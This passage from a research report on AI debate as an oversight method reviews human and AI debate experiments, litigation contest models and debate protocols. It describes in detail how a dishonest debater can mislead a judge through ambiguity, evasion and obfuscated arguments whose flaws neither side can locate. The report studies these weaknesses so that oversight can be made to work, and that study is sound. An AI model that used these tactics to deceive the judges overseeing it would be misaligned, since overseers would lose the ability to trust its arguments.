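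Lind and colleagues point out that early evidence may be an unlucky sample, in which case the losing side's search for more facts corrects it and makes the verdict more accurate. If the early evidence was representative, the same search hides how strong the better case is. The toy model earlier in this report treated the advocate gap as independent of the truth advantage. Among these students the two were negatively related, because the lawyer with the worse case worked harder.

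Pairing a partisan with a neutral lawyer creates a kind of advocate gap, because only one of them is trying to win. It moved the evidence 8 to 13 points towards the partisan. A neutral lawyer with three-quarters of the facts on her side would still have had 67% of the evidence before the judge in her favour when facing a partisan, compared with 64% if both lawyers were partisans. But nobody judged the case, so the experiment has no accuracy figure. There were also only eight pairs for each lopsided pairing, and every lawyer was a student at the same stage of training.

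Advocates can also differ in what they know. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010) compared trials in which the parties bring out the facts with trials in which a neutral judge does, and varied what each party privately knew. This ought to matter, because an advocate can press for a hidden fact only if she suspects that it exists. Otherwise, she depends on the judge to ask the right question.

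The experiment therefore varied one component of the advocate gap, although its purpose was to compare procedures. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) used the experimental data to test whether silence is treated differently under the two procedures when the decisive fact was never revealed. A judge in an AI debate faces the same problem when neither debater mentions the decisive fact.

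In theory, unequal searching can bias a judge even when both sides tell the truth. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court that compares the most favourable evidence from each party, and an inquisitorial court that takes the average of what a neutral investigator finds. It concludes that neither always does better. As an illustration, suppose that the evidence is balanced and that the strength of each piece is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of nine pieces will have an average strength of 0.9 and the best of four 0.8, so the side that looked at nine pieces tends to come out ahead, although its case is no better.

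### Opposing experts on mathematics problems

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, collected listeners' verdicts on mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each question had two possible answers. Before each question they picked two participants at random to be experts, showed them the correct answer and had each recommend "a" or "b" to the rest of the group, usually eleven people. Listeners won 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. One expert gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly, and the other gained the same amount for every listener who answered wrongly. The listeners knew that the experts had opposing interests, but not which expert gained from correct answers.

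The listeners paid attention to the experts' recommendations, although game theory says they should ignore such "cheap talk", in which lying carries no penalty. They did better than a control group who answered alone, and the improvement came from questions on which both experts told the truth. The listeners seem to have assumed that two opponents who agreed must be right.

This makes the result less encouraging for AI debate. The rule of thumb worked because experts who stood to gain from misleading people sometimes told the truth anyway. If one expert always lies and the other never does, they always disagree, and the rule is useless. Training that rewards debaters for winning would tend to remove the reluctance to lie that the rule depends on.

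Fines for lying made the experts more truthful and further improved the listeners' answers. Somewhat surprisingly, a $1 fine could work as well as a $15 fine. An expert who fooled all eleven listeners would earn $5.50, so only the $15 fine made a successful lie unprofitable.

In *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), the condition closest to a debate gave each expert three turns to offer reasons and answer the other's. The experts' recommendations always conflicted in this condition, so listeners could not use agreement as a clue. Even so, listeners who read the transcript did better than those who saw only the recommendations. Reasons also brought listeners with low mathematics scores up to the level of those with high scores, although people still did worse on hard questions than on easy ones.

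None of these conditions set a strong expert against a weak one. Boudreau and McCubbins changed the rules but matched experts by chance, drawing new ones for each question. Both experts knew the answer and could choose their reasons from a prepared list of correct and incorrect ones. The list probably narrowed any difference in skill, because a poor liar did not have to invent a plausible mistake.

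### Physics debates at OpenAI

In late 2019, OpenAI researchers ran debates between people as a direct rehearsal for AI debate. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team took short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

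Free-form debate did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on it. The dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it or reply with a new one. Sometimes the dishonest debater made only true statements but broke the problem down in a misleading way, and the honest debater then spent the debate attacking that breakdown instead of building a case.

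Other lies relied on ambiguity. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't increase. If it means the ice alone, its displacement increases, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made it true. An explanation of the trick needed more words than the format allowed and was hard for the judge to follow.

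The team responded by making the debaters narrow the argument, round by round, to a single disputed claim. They also devised a form of cross-examination in which a debater can question an earlier version of the opponent, who doesn't know how the argument has developed since. Nobody can copy a person, so the team proposed substitutes, such as a teammate who leaves the room before the debate begins and later answers the same question.

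Barnes and colleagues report no accuracy figures and did not rate the debaters, so these experiments cannot show how accuracy changes with the gap between advocates. The team did deliberately favour the liar, to make the test conservative, by letting the dishonest debater choose which objection the next round would be about when several were in dispute. But this handicap came from the rules rather than from a gap between the advocates, and the team did not compare the rule with a fairer one.

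The experiments do show that equal advocates are not enough. Elizabeth Barnes sometimes argued both sides herself, which removes any difference in skill. In a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, she built an argument for the wrong answer from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. This was an early example of an obfuscated argument, one with an error that neither side can locate. In the toy model's terms, the advocate gap was zero and the truth advantage was too small to help.

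### Reading debates with one or two turns

Errors are easier to count when questions are about a long story, because anyone who reads the whole story can usually find the answer. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers about stories of around 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Each argument came with one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story and any other material.

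The quotations made workers more accurate, but adding arguments did not help further. On the largest group of questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because the writers hadn't rebutted each other.

In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) commissioned counter-arguments, kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also saw opening arguments, and 72.2% when counter-arguments were added. The differences were not statistically significant, so the arguments may not have reduced accuracy,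 but there is no sign that they helped.

A later experiment with AI debaters suggests that rebuttals help modestly on harder questions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges who read a separate case for each side, without rebuttals, were almost as accurate on easy questions as judges who read a full debate (82.2% against 82.5%). On hard questions, accuracy was 62.0% without rebuttals and 65.7% with a full debate.

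The closest thing to a deliberate gap between advocates in these reading experiments is the way the human writers were paid. In the one-turn experiment, a writer earned 10 cents for each judge who chose a correct answer she had defended and 50 cents for each who chose an incorrect one. In the two-turn experiment, these amounts were 20 cents and 75 cents. Parrish and colleagues paid more for incorrect answers because they are harder to defend, but this also gave the dishonest side a stronger reason to work. They used one payment scheme throughout each experiment, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

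For a sample of stories in the two-turn experiment, the researchers rated how close each argument came to the best one they could imagine, on a scale from 1 to 10. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for incorrect ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. The honest side's arguments were still slightly better despite the higher bonuses, but judges gained nothing from reading the arguments.

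Differences between arguments also show how an advocate can gain votes without being right. In the one-turn experiment, the share of workers choosing an answer rose by 4.2 percentage points with each additional quotation in the argument for it, and by 1.2 points with each additional ten words. This is a small outcome swing. Arguments for correct and incorrect answers were about equally long, so length did not appear to favour the truth. Parrish and colleagues did not assign the lengths, however, so the longer arguments may have won votes for other reasons.

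### Skilled debaters and weak ones

Parrish's judges could skim the story and form their own opinion. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software confirmed as genuine. These judges could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked, with a small penalty to their score. Debaters therefore had reason to expect that someone would challenge a false claim. Michael and colleagues suggest that these differences explain why debate helped in their experiment and not in the earlier ones.

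Michael and colleagues recruited nineteen people, each of whom took part as both debater and judge. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The researchers used similar stories, but only questions that people had usually got wrong when given 45 seconds to search the text. They also had GPT-4 play the expert roles, with people still judging.

| Advocates | Judge accuracy after debate | Judge accuracy after consultancy |
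|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The human debates were also shorter than the consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remains so after adjusting for who judged (p = 0.049).

Michael and colleagues see a trend in the table. Moving from weak AI advocates to skilled human ones raises accuracy in debate and lowers it in consultancy. If the trend continued, debate would become more useful as AI systems improved. But neither AI figure differs significantly from either human figure, so chance could explain the trend.

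The comparison also doesn't test unequal advocates, because it replaces two weak debaters with two strong ones who are still roughly matched. In the toy model, the advocate gap stays near zero and any change in accuracy reflects the truth advantage. A larger truth advantage among stronger debaters would agree with what Khan and colleagues found for AI debaters, but it wouldn't show what happens when only one debater improves.

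Two copies of GPT-4 may even have been unequal opponents, with the one defending the correct answer at an advantage. Judges of GPT-4 consultancies were right 87% of the time when the model defended a wrong answer and 74% when it defended a correct one. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar.

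GPT-4 also repeated quotations more often than people did, with about a third of the text it quoted in debates having already been used, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated it well below human debaters at responding to its opponent. Its results are a poor guide to later models, but they illustrate how a debate between evenly matched advocates can fail because neither finds the evidence that would settle it.

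### The lies that debaters missed

Michael and colleagues examined the debates in which judges chose the wrong answer and found that in 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence. They infer that better debaters would make fewer such mistakes, so accuracy could rise as skill improves. Judges caused many errors too. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. (A debate could have more than one kind of error.)

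The error analysis covers only wrong verdicts, which weakens the inference. It includes mistakes that lost the debate for the honest side but leaves out those that lost it for the dishonest side, because they led to correct verdicts. Michael and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily, and some of the 84% may be due to these omissions.

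Stronger dishonest debaters could cancel the gain from better honest play. Accuracy in the 154 human debates was 84%, or about 130 correct verdicts and 24 wrong ones. Honest debaters' lapses contributed to about 11 of the errors, and if perfect honest play had reversed all 11, accuracy would have been about 92%. But if the dishonest debaters had also improved, and better lies had reversed one in ten of the correct verdicts, the 13 new errors would have lowered accuracy to 83%, slightly below the actual 84%. If better lies had reversed one in four, accuracy would have been about 70%. The one in ten and one in four are invented, and nobody knows the real fraction.

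Missed truths are much easier to spot than missed lies. A researcher can show that an honest debater overlooked a decisive passage by pointing to it in the story. But to show that a dishonest debater overlooked a winning lie, the researcher has to invent the lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it. Michael and colleagues say this is why they could not settle the question from their transcripts.

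There is some evidence that the dishonest debaters were trying. They competed on their own leaderboard and often took longer to write their speeches than honest debaters did. The platform therefore withheld each speech until both were ready, so that judges could not identify the liar by the delay. Lind and colleagues also saw extra effort from the law students who had the worse case.

Trying hard to win one debate is different from searching systematically for a strategy that wins many. OpenAI's researchers came closer to a systematic search, because they wanted to find failures and redesign the format around them. They found several ways to lie successfully. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. This may be because a quotation can settle many questions about a story, but not a question about how a melting iceberg behaves. It may also be because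 nobody was working full-time on breaking their format.

If stories leave debaters less room to lie, the 84% should hold up against stronger debaters on similar questions. If the debaters had not yet found the best lies, the figure is too optimistic, because AI systems that practise over far more debates could find them. Irving and Askell's warning about experts who are inexperienced at lying applies here, even though these participants were experienced debaters. Competitive debate teaches people to defend an assigned side, but it gives them little practice at misrepresenting a text that their opponent has also read.

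### A strong liar against a weak truth-teller

None of these experiments measured how good the advocates were and then gave the wrong answer to the better one. Lind and colleagues created a difference in motive but collected no verdicts. Parrish and colleagues paid more for successful lies but never varied how much more. In the other experiments, researchers assigned roles without regard to strength or tried to keep the two sides equal. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about how accuracy falls as a liar becomes stronger than the person trying to expose the lie.

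Researchers who wanted to simulate two copies of one AI system reasonably chose equal advocates. As a result, the evidence is stronger on whether debate works under its intended conditions than on what happens when those conditions fail.

The missing comparison is possible, since researchers at the AI developer Anthropic (2023) made a version of it with AI debaters. They varied the debaters' strength by using a model at several stages of training and best-of-N with different numbers of candidates. They matched these debaters against each other on questions about stories that the AI judge could not read. The difference in strength between the honest and dishonest debaters seriously affected the judge's accuracy. Training the judge reduced this effect but left much room for improvement. However, the debaters wrote their arguments without seeing each other's, so a weak honest debater could not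 reply to a specific lie.

A human version would not need many debates if the effect is similar to the one in the toy model, where accuracy falls from 73% to 50% when the dishonest debater is one unit stronger. By the standard formula, about 66 debates with equal advocates and 66 with a stronger liar would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. Michael and colleagues ran more human debates than that in total. Detecting a smaller fall, from 84% to 74%, would take about 257 debates in each group, which would be expensive with skilled people but cheap with AI systems.

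## Computing power that can be copied, and advocates who cannot

A litigant who wants the best lawyer in town may find that the other side has already hired her, because she can work on only a few cases at a time and nobody can copy her. Every human advocate in the court studies and staged debates was scarce in this way. Language models are not, because anyone who can run one can run a thousand identical copies and let each work for a minute or a day.

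The price is low too. For an experiment on debate, the research group Arcadia Alignment had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write about 52,500 solutions, critiques and rebuttals for each question. This cost about $500 per question, or roughly a cent per text.

A developer who runs both sides of a debate can therefore remove one kind of gap between advocates by giving each side the same model and the same running time, which no court can do with lawyers. But if the two sides buy their own computing power, the gap could be wider than any between two law firms, because the supply of good lawyers would no longer limit what a rich party can buy.

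### What extra spending buys

Economists who study litigation often treat a trial as a contest in which spending raises the chance of winning. A simple version of their formula is

P = Fx / (Fx + y)

P is the chance that the honest side wins, x is what the honest side spends, y is what the dishonest side spends, and F is the weight of truth. When F is 1, being right gives no advantage, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

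Katz, in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, derives the formula from a simple model of a judge. The judge starts from the strength of the case's merits, M, adds one side's arguments, subtracts the other's, and finds for whoever is ahead after some random noise. Each side's arguments grow with the logarithm of its spending, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount. If the noise has a logistic distribution, the formula follows, with F = e^M. The toy model earlier in this report is the same model in different notation. Its truth advantage t is the logarithm of F, and its advocate gap g is the logarithm of x/y.

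With F = 3, an honest side that spends as much as the liar wins 75% of the time. That falls to 60% if the liar spends twice as much and 50% if the liar spends three times as much. If both sides double their spending, these percentages stay the same, because only the ratio matters.

The size of the damage depends on how much spending matters. One way to vary this is to raise x and y to a power m before putting them into the formula. The table gives the honest side's chance of winning, again with F = 3.

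| Spending | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Liar spends double | 68% | 60% | 43% |
| Liar spends triple | 63% | 50% | 25% |

In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001), whether a court reaches just results at low cost depends on a quantity like m, which is how decisive effort is relative to true fault. Equal budgets are attractive because a developer can set them without knowing m.

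In AI debate, m could be high. *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) derives this family of formulas from a court that updates its beliefs on the evidence it sees. The curve is smooth only when the parties are unsure of the court's starting beliefs. If they know those beliefs exactly, the bigger spender is certain to win. Lawyers know little about a new jury, but an AI debater may have practised thousands of times against one fixed judge. A small advantage could then decide far more cases than it would in court.

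Skaperdas and Vaidya also assume that the court cannot see what each side spent, but a developer can tell the judge both budgets. In Katz's model, a judge who knew the budgets could subtract the effect of the extra spending and return to 75%, though a real judge probably could not do this accurately.

### When both sides pay

Katz's model also predicts what rivals will spend when each chooses for itself. Each side keeps spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. If both face the same stakes and the same prices, they spend the same amount, whoever is right. With F = 3, each spends about 19% of the sum in dispute, or more than a third between them, and the honest side's chance of winning is still 75%. But if the liar has twice as much at stake, or buys computing power at half the price, it buys twice as much as the honest side, whose chance falls to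 60%.

Evidence from arbitration fits the case of equal stakes. In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), Orley Ashenfelter, David Bloom and Gordon Dahl studied New Jersey wage disputes in which the arbitrator had to choose one side's final offer. Hiring a lawyer helped a side whose opponent had none, but the gain cancelled out when both sides hired one. Each side therefore had a good reason to pay for a lawyer, although together they would have done better if neither had.

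This supports the idea that equal additions cancel, but it cannot confirm the formula, because equal additions can also cancel in a second formula that Skaperdas and Vaidya derive, which uses the difference in spending rather than the ratio. The parties also chose whether to hire a lawyer, so the study has the same selection problem as the court studies. And because a wage dispute has no correct answer on record, the study can measure an outcome swing but not accuracy.

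### Advocates for sale

Agmon (2021), in *Undercutting Justice*, argues that selling legal representation on a market removes the usual justification for adversarial courts. One common defence of these courts resembles the invisible hand in economics. Each lawyer argues only for her client rather than seeking the truth, but the judge hears the best case for both sides, the biases cancel, and the judge is well placed to work out what happened. Another defence appeals to the division of labour. The lawyers build the cases and the judge only decides between them, because a judge who had to build both cases herself would find it hard to become impartial again afterwards.

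Agmon objects that better representation costs more, whether from lawyers, experts or investigators. If the judge hears one side's case at its best but not the other's, the biases no longer cancel. The usual defences therefore depend on two conditions that their supporters rarely state. The parties must have equal representation, or at least an equal opportunity to get it, and each party's representation must be good enough. Agmon does not equate paying for a good lawyer with bribing a judge, because money matters little when the evidence and the law are conclusive, and otherwise it only raises the chance of winning.

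When one developer runs both debaters, no market determines what each one gets, and the developer can make their resources equal at almost no cost. Agmon's argument then has little force against AI debate. It is harder to make sure that representation is good enough, and the contest formula does not account for this condition. The formula gives the same 75% whether each side has a dollar or a million dollars, which cannot be right if a dollar is too little to pay for reading the documents. A company that uses debate to decide whether its own new model is safe to release also has a stake in the verdict, and it could keep both budgets equal but too small for a critic to find anything.

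When rival parties bring their own AI, for example to an arbitrator in a contract dispute, the argument applies in full and may even be stronger than it is for lawyers. A company that has already hired the best law firm gains little from hiring the next nine, but it can always buy more running time for its AI. But cheap models could also give a decent advocate to people who now have none. A market in AI advocates might therefore come closer than a market in lawyers to giving everyone good enough representation, while making representation less equal. How much less equal depends on how much extra computing power affects the result.

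### Strengthening one role at a time

Arcadia Alignment's experiment is relevant here because it separately varied the computing power given to each role. One model proposed a solution, a critic attacked it, and in some versions the proposer replied. The 28 questions came from programming contests, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, and Sonnet 4.6 got each one right at most 60% of the time. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged how likely each solution was to be correct.

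Arcadia Alignment strengthened a role with best-of-N sampling, which generates several outputs and keeps the best one. For the critic, this was the critique that most lowered the judge's score, and for the proposer, it was the solution that scored highest after criticism. Arcadia Alignment then measured the share of submitted solutions that were correct. This is the proposer's accuracy rather than the judge's, and it is what matters if debate is used as a training method.

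Without a critic, a stronger proposer gained about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming questions, it convinced the judge more often but was right less often. Adding a critic fixed this problem, but giving that critic ten drafts instead of one made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of question. A round of rebuttal helped on the programming questions and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Strengthening the rebuttal, like strengthening the critic, added almost nothing.

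This seems to conflict with Anthropic's 2023 experiment, in which a difference in strength between debaters strongly affected the judge's accuracy. Part of the explanation may be that the critic had a different role. In Anthropic's experiment, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Arcadia Alignment's critic attacked every solution, right or wrong, and was instructed never to concede. If a stronger critic lowers the scores of good and bad solutions by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change and the proposer submits the same solution. The critic can then win many more debates without changing the quality of the answers.

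The null result is also fairly weak. Arcadia Alignment calls it inconclusive because the estimates become noisier as selection concentrates on a few critiques, which would hide a small benefit. The stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming questions, those where the model was barely able to find a numerical counterexample.

In one of the five, the proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. Two critics tried it on a centre with two neighbours, where the formula gives 6. The weaker critic also got 6 and so found no counterexample, and the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. The stronger critic got 4 and declared the formula wrong, and with that critique the judge put the proposer's chance at zero. The correct answer is 5. (The walker reaches a neighbour on steps 1, 3, 5 and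 so on, and needs three such visits on average to have seen both.) The stronger critic was therefore right to reject the formula, but made an arithmetic mistake in doing so. Best-of-N selected this critique because it convinced the judge, and a critique with a similar mistake could have led the judge to reject a correct solution.

A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post suggests that the copies are better used to average the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques than to find the harshest one. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the harshest critique added little, except on the programming questions with rebuttals. The court evidence has no counterpart to averaging, because a court cannot try the same case fifty times with the same lawyer and take the mean.

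To save money, the experimenters also turned off the models' ability to reason before writing. Critics therefore often raised several false objections before a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that could think first might gain more from extra computing power. Best-of-10 also applies much less pressure than training both roles. So the experiment gives some reason to expect a low m for critics in this setting, but little reason to expect one elsewhere.

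### Flaws that neither side can find

Giving both debaters equal computing power is less useful when one has a harder task. Defending a false answer can take little computing power while finding the flaw in the defence takes a lot. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that they could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments, which had appeared in OpenAI's physics debates. In these arguments, both debaters know there is an error but neither can locate it.

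Suppose, for example, that the question is whether 8,051 is prime. It is not, and quick tests can establish this without finding any factors. The liar says that it is prime, arguing that otherwise it would have a factor from 2 to 89, since its square root is just under 90. The liar then claims that it has no factor from 2 to 29, none from 30 to 59, and none from 60 to 89, so it must be prime.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the three claims is false, but to win she has to challenge the right one. With a number this small, she can try every candidate and find 83. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with around 10^308 candidates. The quick tests still work on a number of that size, but finding its factors is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty. If the liar splits the candidates into ten ranges and splits each challenged range into ten again,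 an honest debater who guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking the right range in all of the first five rounds. It takes about 308 rounds to get down to single numbers.

Copying does not help the honest debater here. Even if she knew everything the liar knows, she would be no closer to finding the flaw, because the liar doesn't know where it is either.

The honest debater could present her own proof that the number is not prime. But the liar can reply that some step in it must be wrong, without saying which, and she can say no more than that about the liar's argument. The judge then has two long arguments, and neither debater can point to an error in the other's. Every step of the honest argument would pass a check, but so would almost every step of the dishonest one.

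Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because the honest side could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in her proof would be easy to find and a factor would not. Their physics debates worry them more, because there the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. To construct such an argument, they write, the liar picks a claim related to the answer that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The liar argues that this claim supports the answer, then repeats the process. After ten such claims in defence of a wrong answer, about five will be false, and the liar doesn't need to know which.

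Honest arguments about the same questions were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two, and each already had more than twenty steps. In one, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater.

The contest formula can represent this if each side's spending has its own exponent, as Katz's version allows. Suppose that F = 3, the liar's exponent is 1 and the honest side's is 0.5. If each side spends one unit, the honest side wins 75% of the time. If both budgets grow ninefold, this falls to 50%, and if they grow a hundredfold, to 23%. With the exponents swapped, a hundredfold increase raises the honest side's chance of winning from 75% to 97%. More computing power for both sides can therefore improve debate or make it worse, even when their budgets are equal. On the reading questions that Khan and colleagues used, being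 right became more of an advantage as the debaters became more persuasive, which suggests that the honest side has the larger exponent there. With obfuscated arguments, the liar has the larger exponent.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. That is likely when the argument is short compared with the available computing power, or when it could be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

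### Writing out every step

One response is to ban the unexplained claims that make obfuscation possible. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) did this and proved that an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a liar with unlimited computing power. The original theory of debate required both debaters to have unlimited computing power.

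The result applies to questions that some procedure can answer in T steps, where a step may be a simple calculation or a human judgement. The simplest form of the debate has three stages.

1. One debater carries out the procedure and writes down every step.
2. The other debater names a step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

An honest debater in the first role writes no wrong steps, so the liar has none to find. An honest debater in the second role reads through the steps and stops at the first wrong one. Each needs computing time roughly proportional to T log T, which is not much more than it takes to answer the question directly. Extra computing power doesn't help the liar, because it can't make a wrong step correct. In the prime number example, the liar would have to write out every division. For 8,051, the false division would be visible, and for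 a 617-digit number, the argument would be far too long to submit.

Human judgement is noisy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to steps that can be answered only with a probability. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the other debater objects, raters look at that study. The first debater wins the whole debate if about three-quarters of them see the flaw, and loses it otherwise.

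This version needs the procedure to be insensitive to small errors. If no single judgement's probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times ε, for some modest K. The number of human judgements then grows with K² and does not depend on T. Even with K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement under the constants in the published protocol. A tighter analysis would presumably lower this number, but the theorem does not yet show how many judgements a real debate would need.

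The protocol also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict people's judgements, and that those judgements are correct. But its most demanding requirement is that a debater can write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when there is a short version that only another AI system could check. For example, a programmer's assistant would have to document why every piece of its code works, including the parts that nobody doubts. Equal budgets are enough under this protocol only because it excludes the questions for which they would not be enough.

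Another line of theory removes the opponent, so there is no advocate gap. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a much weaker judge. It covers the same kind of procedure, one that consults outside judgements.

### Estimating instead of refuting

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep debates short without letting obfuscated arguments win. To do this, they no longer ask the opponent to find the flaw.

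1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

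The prover receives a reward if it gets the direction of the estimator's error right and a penalty if it gets it wrong, and both grow with the size of the error. In the last round, the protocol measures the error against a human judgement. In earlier rounds, it compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by the estimator's new probabilities for the subclaims.

In the earlier example of the large number, the candidates can be split into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. The liar claims that all ten are empty. The estimator can't tell which claim is false, so it gives each one a 90% chance of being true and gives no chance to all ten being true. The liar must then say where 90% is wrong. If it picks a range at random and says the probability is too low, it is right nine times out of ten, gaining 0.1 each time, and loses 0.9 the tenth time,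 so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can withstand the false argument without finding the factor, because the side that made the argument must now point to an error.

The protocol rewards an honest prover only if the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim that could come up and the argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

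A proof in which all ten steps are necessary is much less stable, with a ρ of 10. Suppose an honest prover gives such a proof and a dishonest estimator responds with the same probabilities as before, 90% for each step and zero for all ten together. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each step, so the prover can recover little by challenging any one of them. The protocol cannot distinguish this honest proof from the liar's argument about the ten ranges, and it treats both as failures. It therefore rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. Its designers suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping prover-estimator debate for messier evidence.

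An honest estimator doesn't need stability to resist a liar, but its guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The main theorem has also changed since the first preprint, whose definition of stability made the proof fail. The July 2026 version corrects this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but this treats the number of subclaims per round, q, as a small constant. Their theorem's bound on the estimator's effort contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and about 11 billion for ten. The bound is an upper limit, and a good estimator may need much less. But the theorem does not guarantee that an equal budget is enough, so a developer relying on it would have to give the estimator more computing power than the prover, perhaps far more.

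Even ample computing power isn't enough to produce the estimator. The proof shows that a suitable one exists by describing how to build it, but each step of the construction requires knowing the correct answers. In practice, training would have to find the estimator without them.

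## Does training against itself make debaters equal?

Equal computing budgets make two debaters equal only if both use the computing power equally well. The designers of AI debate hoped to achieve this by having copies of one model debate each other. According to Quanta Magazine, Irving compared this to the self-play that has helped AI systems get better at games. If this approach works, most of the human evidence about unequal advocates has little bearing on AI debate.

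The argument has four premises.

1. Both debaters have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.
2. Debaters with the same weights have the same skill.
3. When debaters have the same skill, the truth decides who wins.
4. Training keeps the debaters equal as they improve.

### What identical weights guarantee

Developers don't always have both debaters share weights. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) started both sides of a prover-estimator debate from the same small model but trained them as separate copies, which allowed them to diverge. Kenton and colleagues used one set of weights for both proposer and critic and gave each role different instructions. They warn that what the model learns in one role may interfere with what it learns in the other. Separate weights would avoid this but take twice the memory.

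*Best Response Shaping* (2024) includes a short proof that a model playing against a copy with the same weights earns the same average reward on both sides. This guarantee covers only averages, and only symmetric games, in which the two players face the same starting positions equally often and the same moves earn them the same rewards. A debate is symmetric if a coin toss decides which copy defends which answer, and each copy then wins half the time.

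Two copies of a model that debate each other will each win half the time on average, however often the honest side wins. If the honest side wins 90% of debates, each copy wins 90% of the time when it has the right answer and 10% when it has the wrong one, which averages 50% if it gets each equally often. If the honest side wins only 10% of debates, the average is still 50%. The proof that the copies are equal as players therefore doesn't establish what matters for the verdict, which is whether the model is as good at defending a right answer as a wrong one, and as good at criticising as at proposing.

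### Arguing for what the model believes

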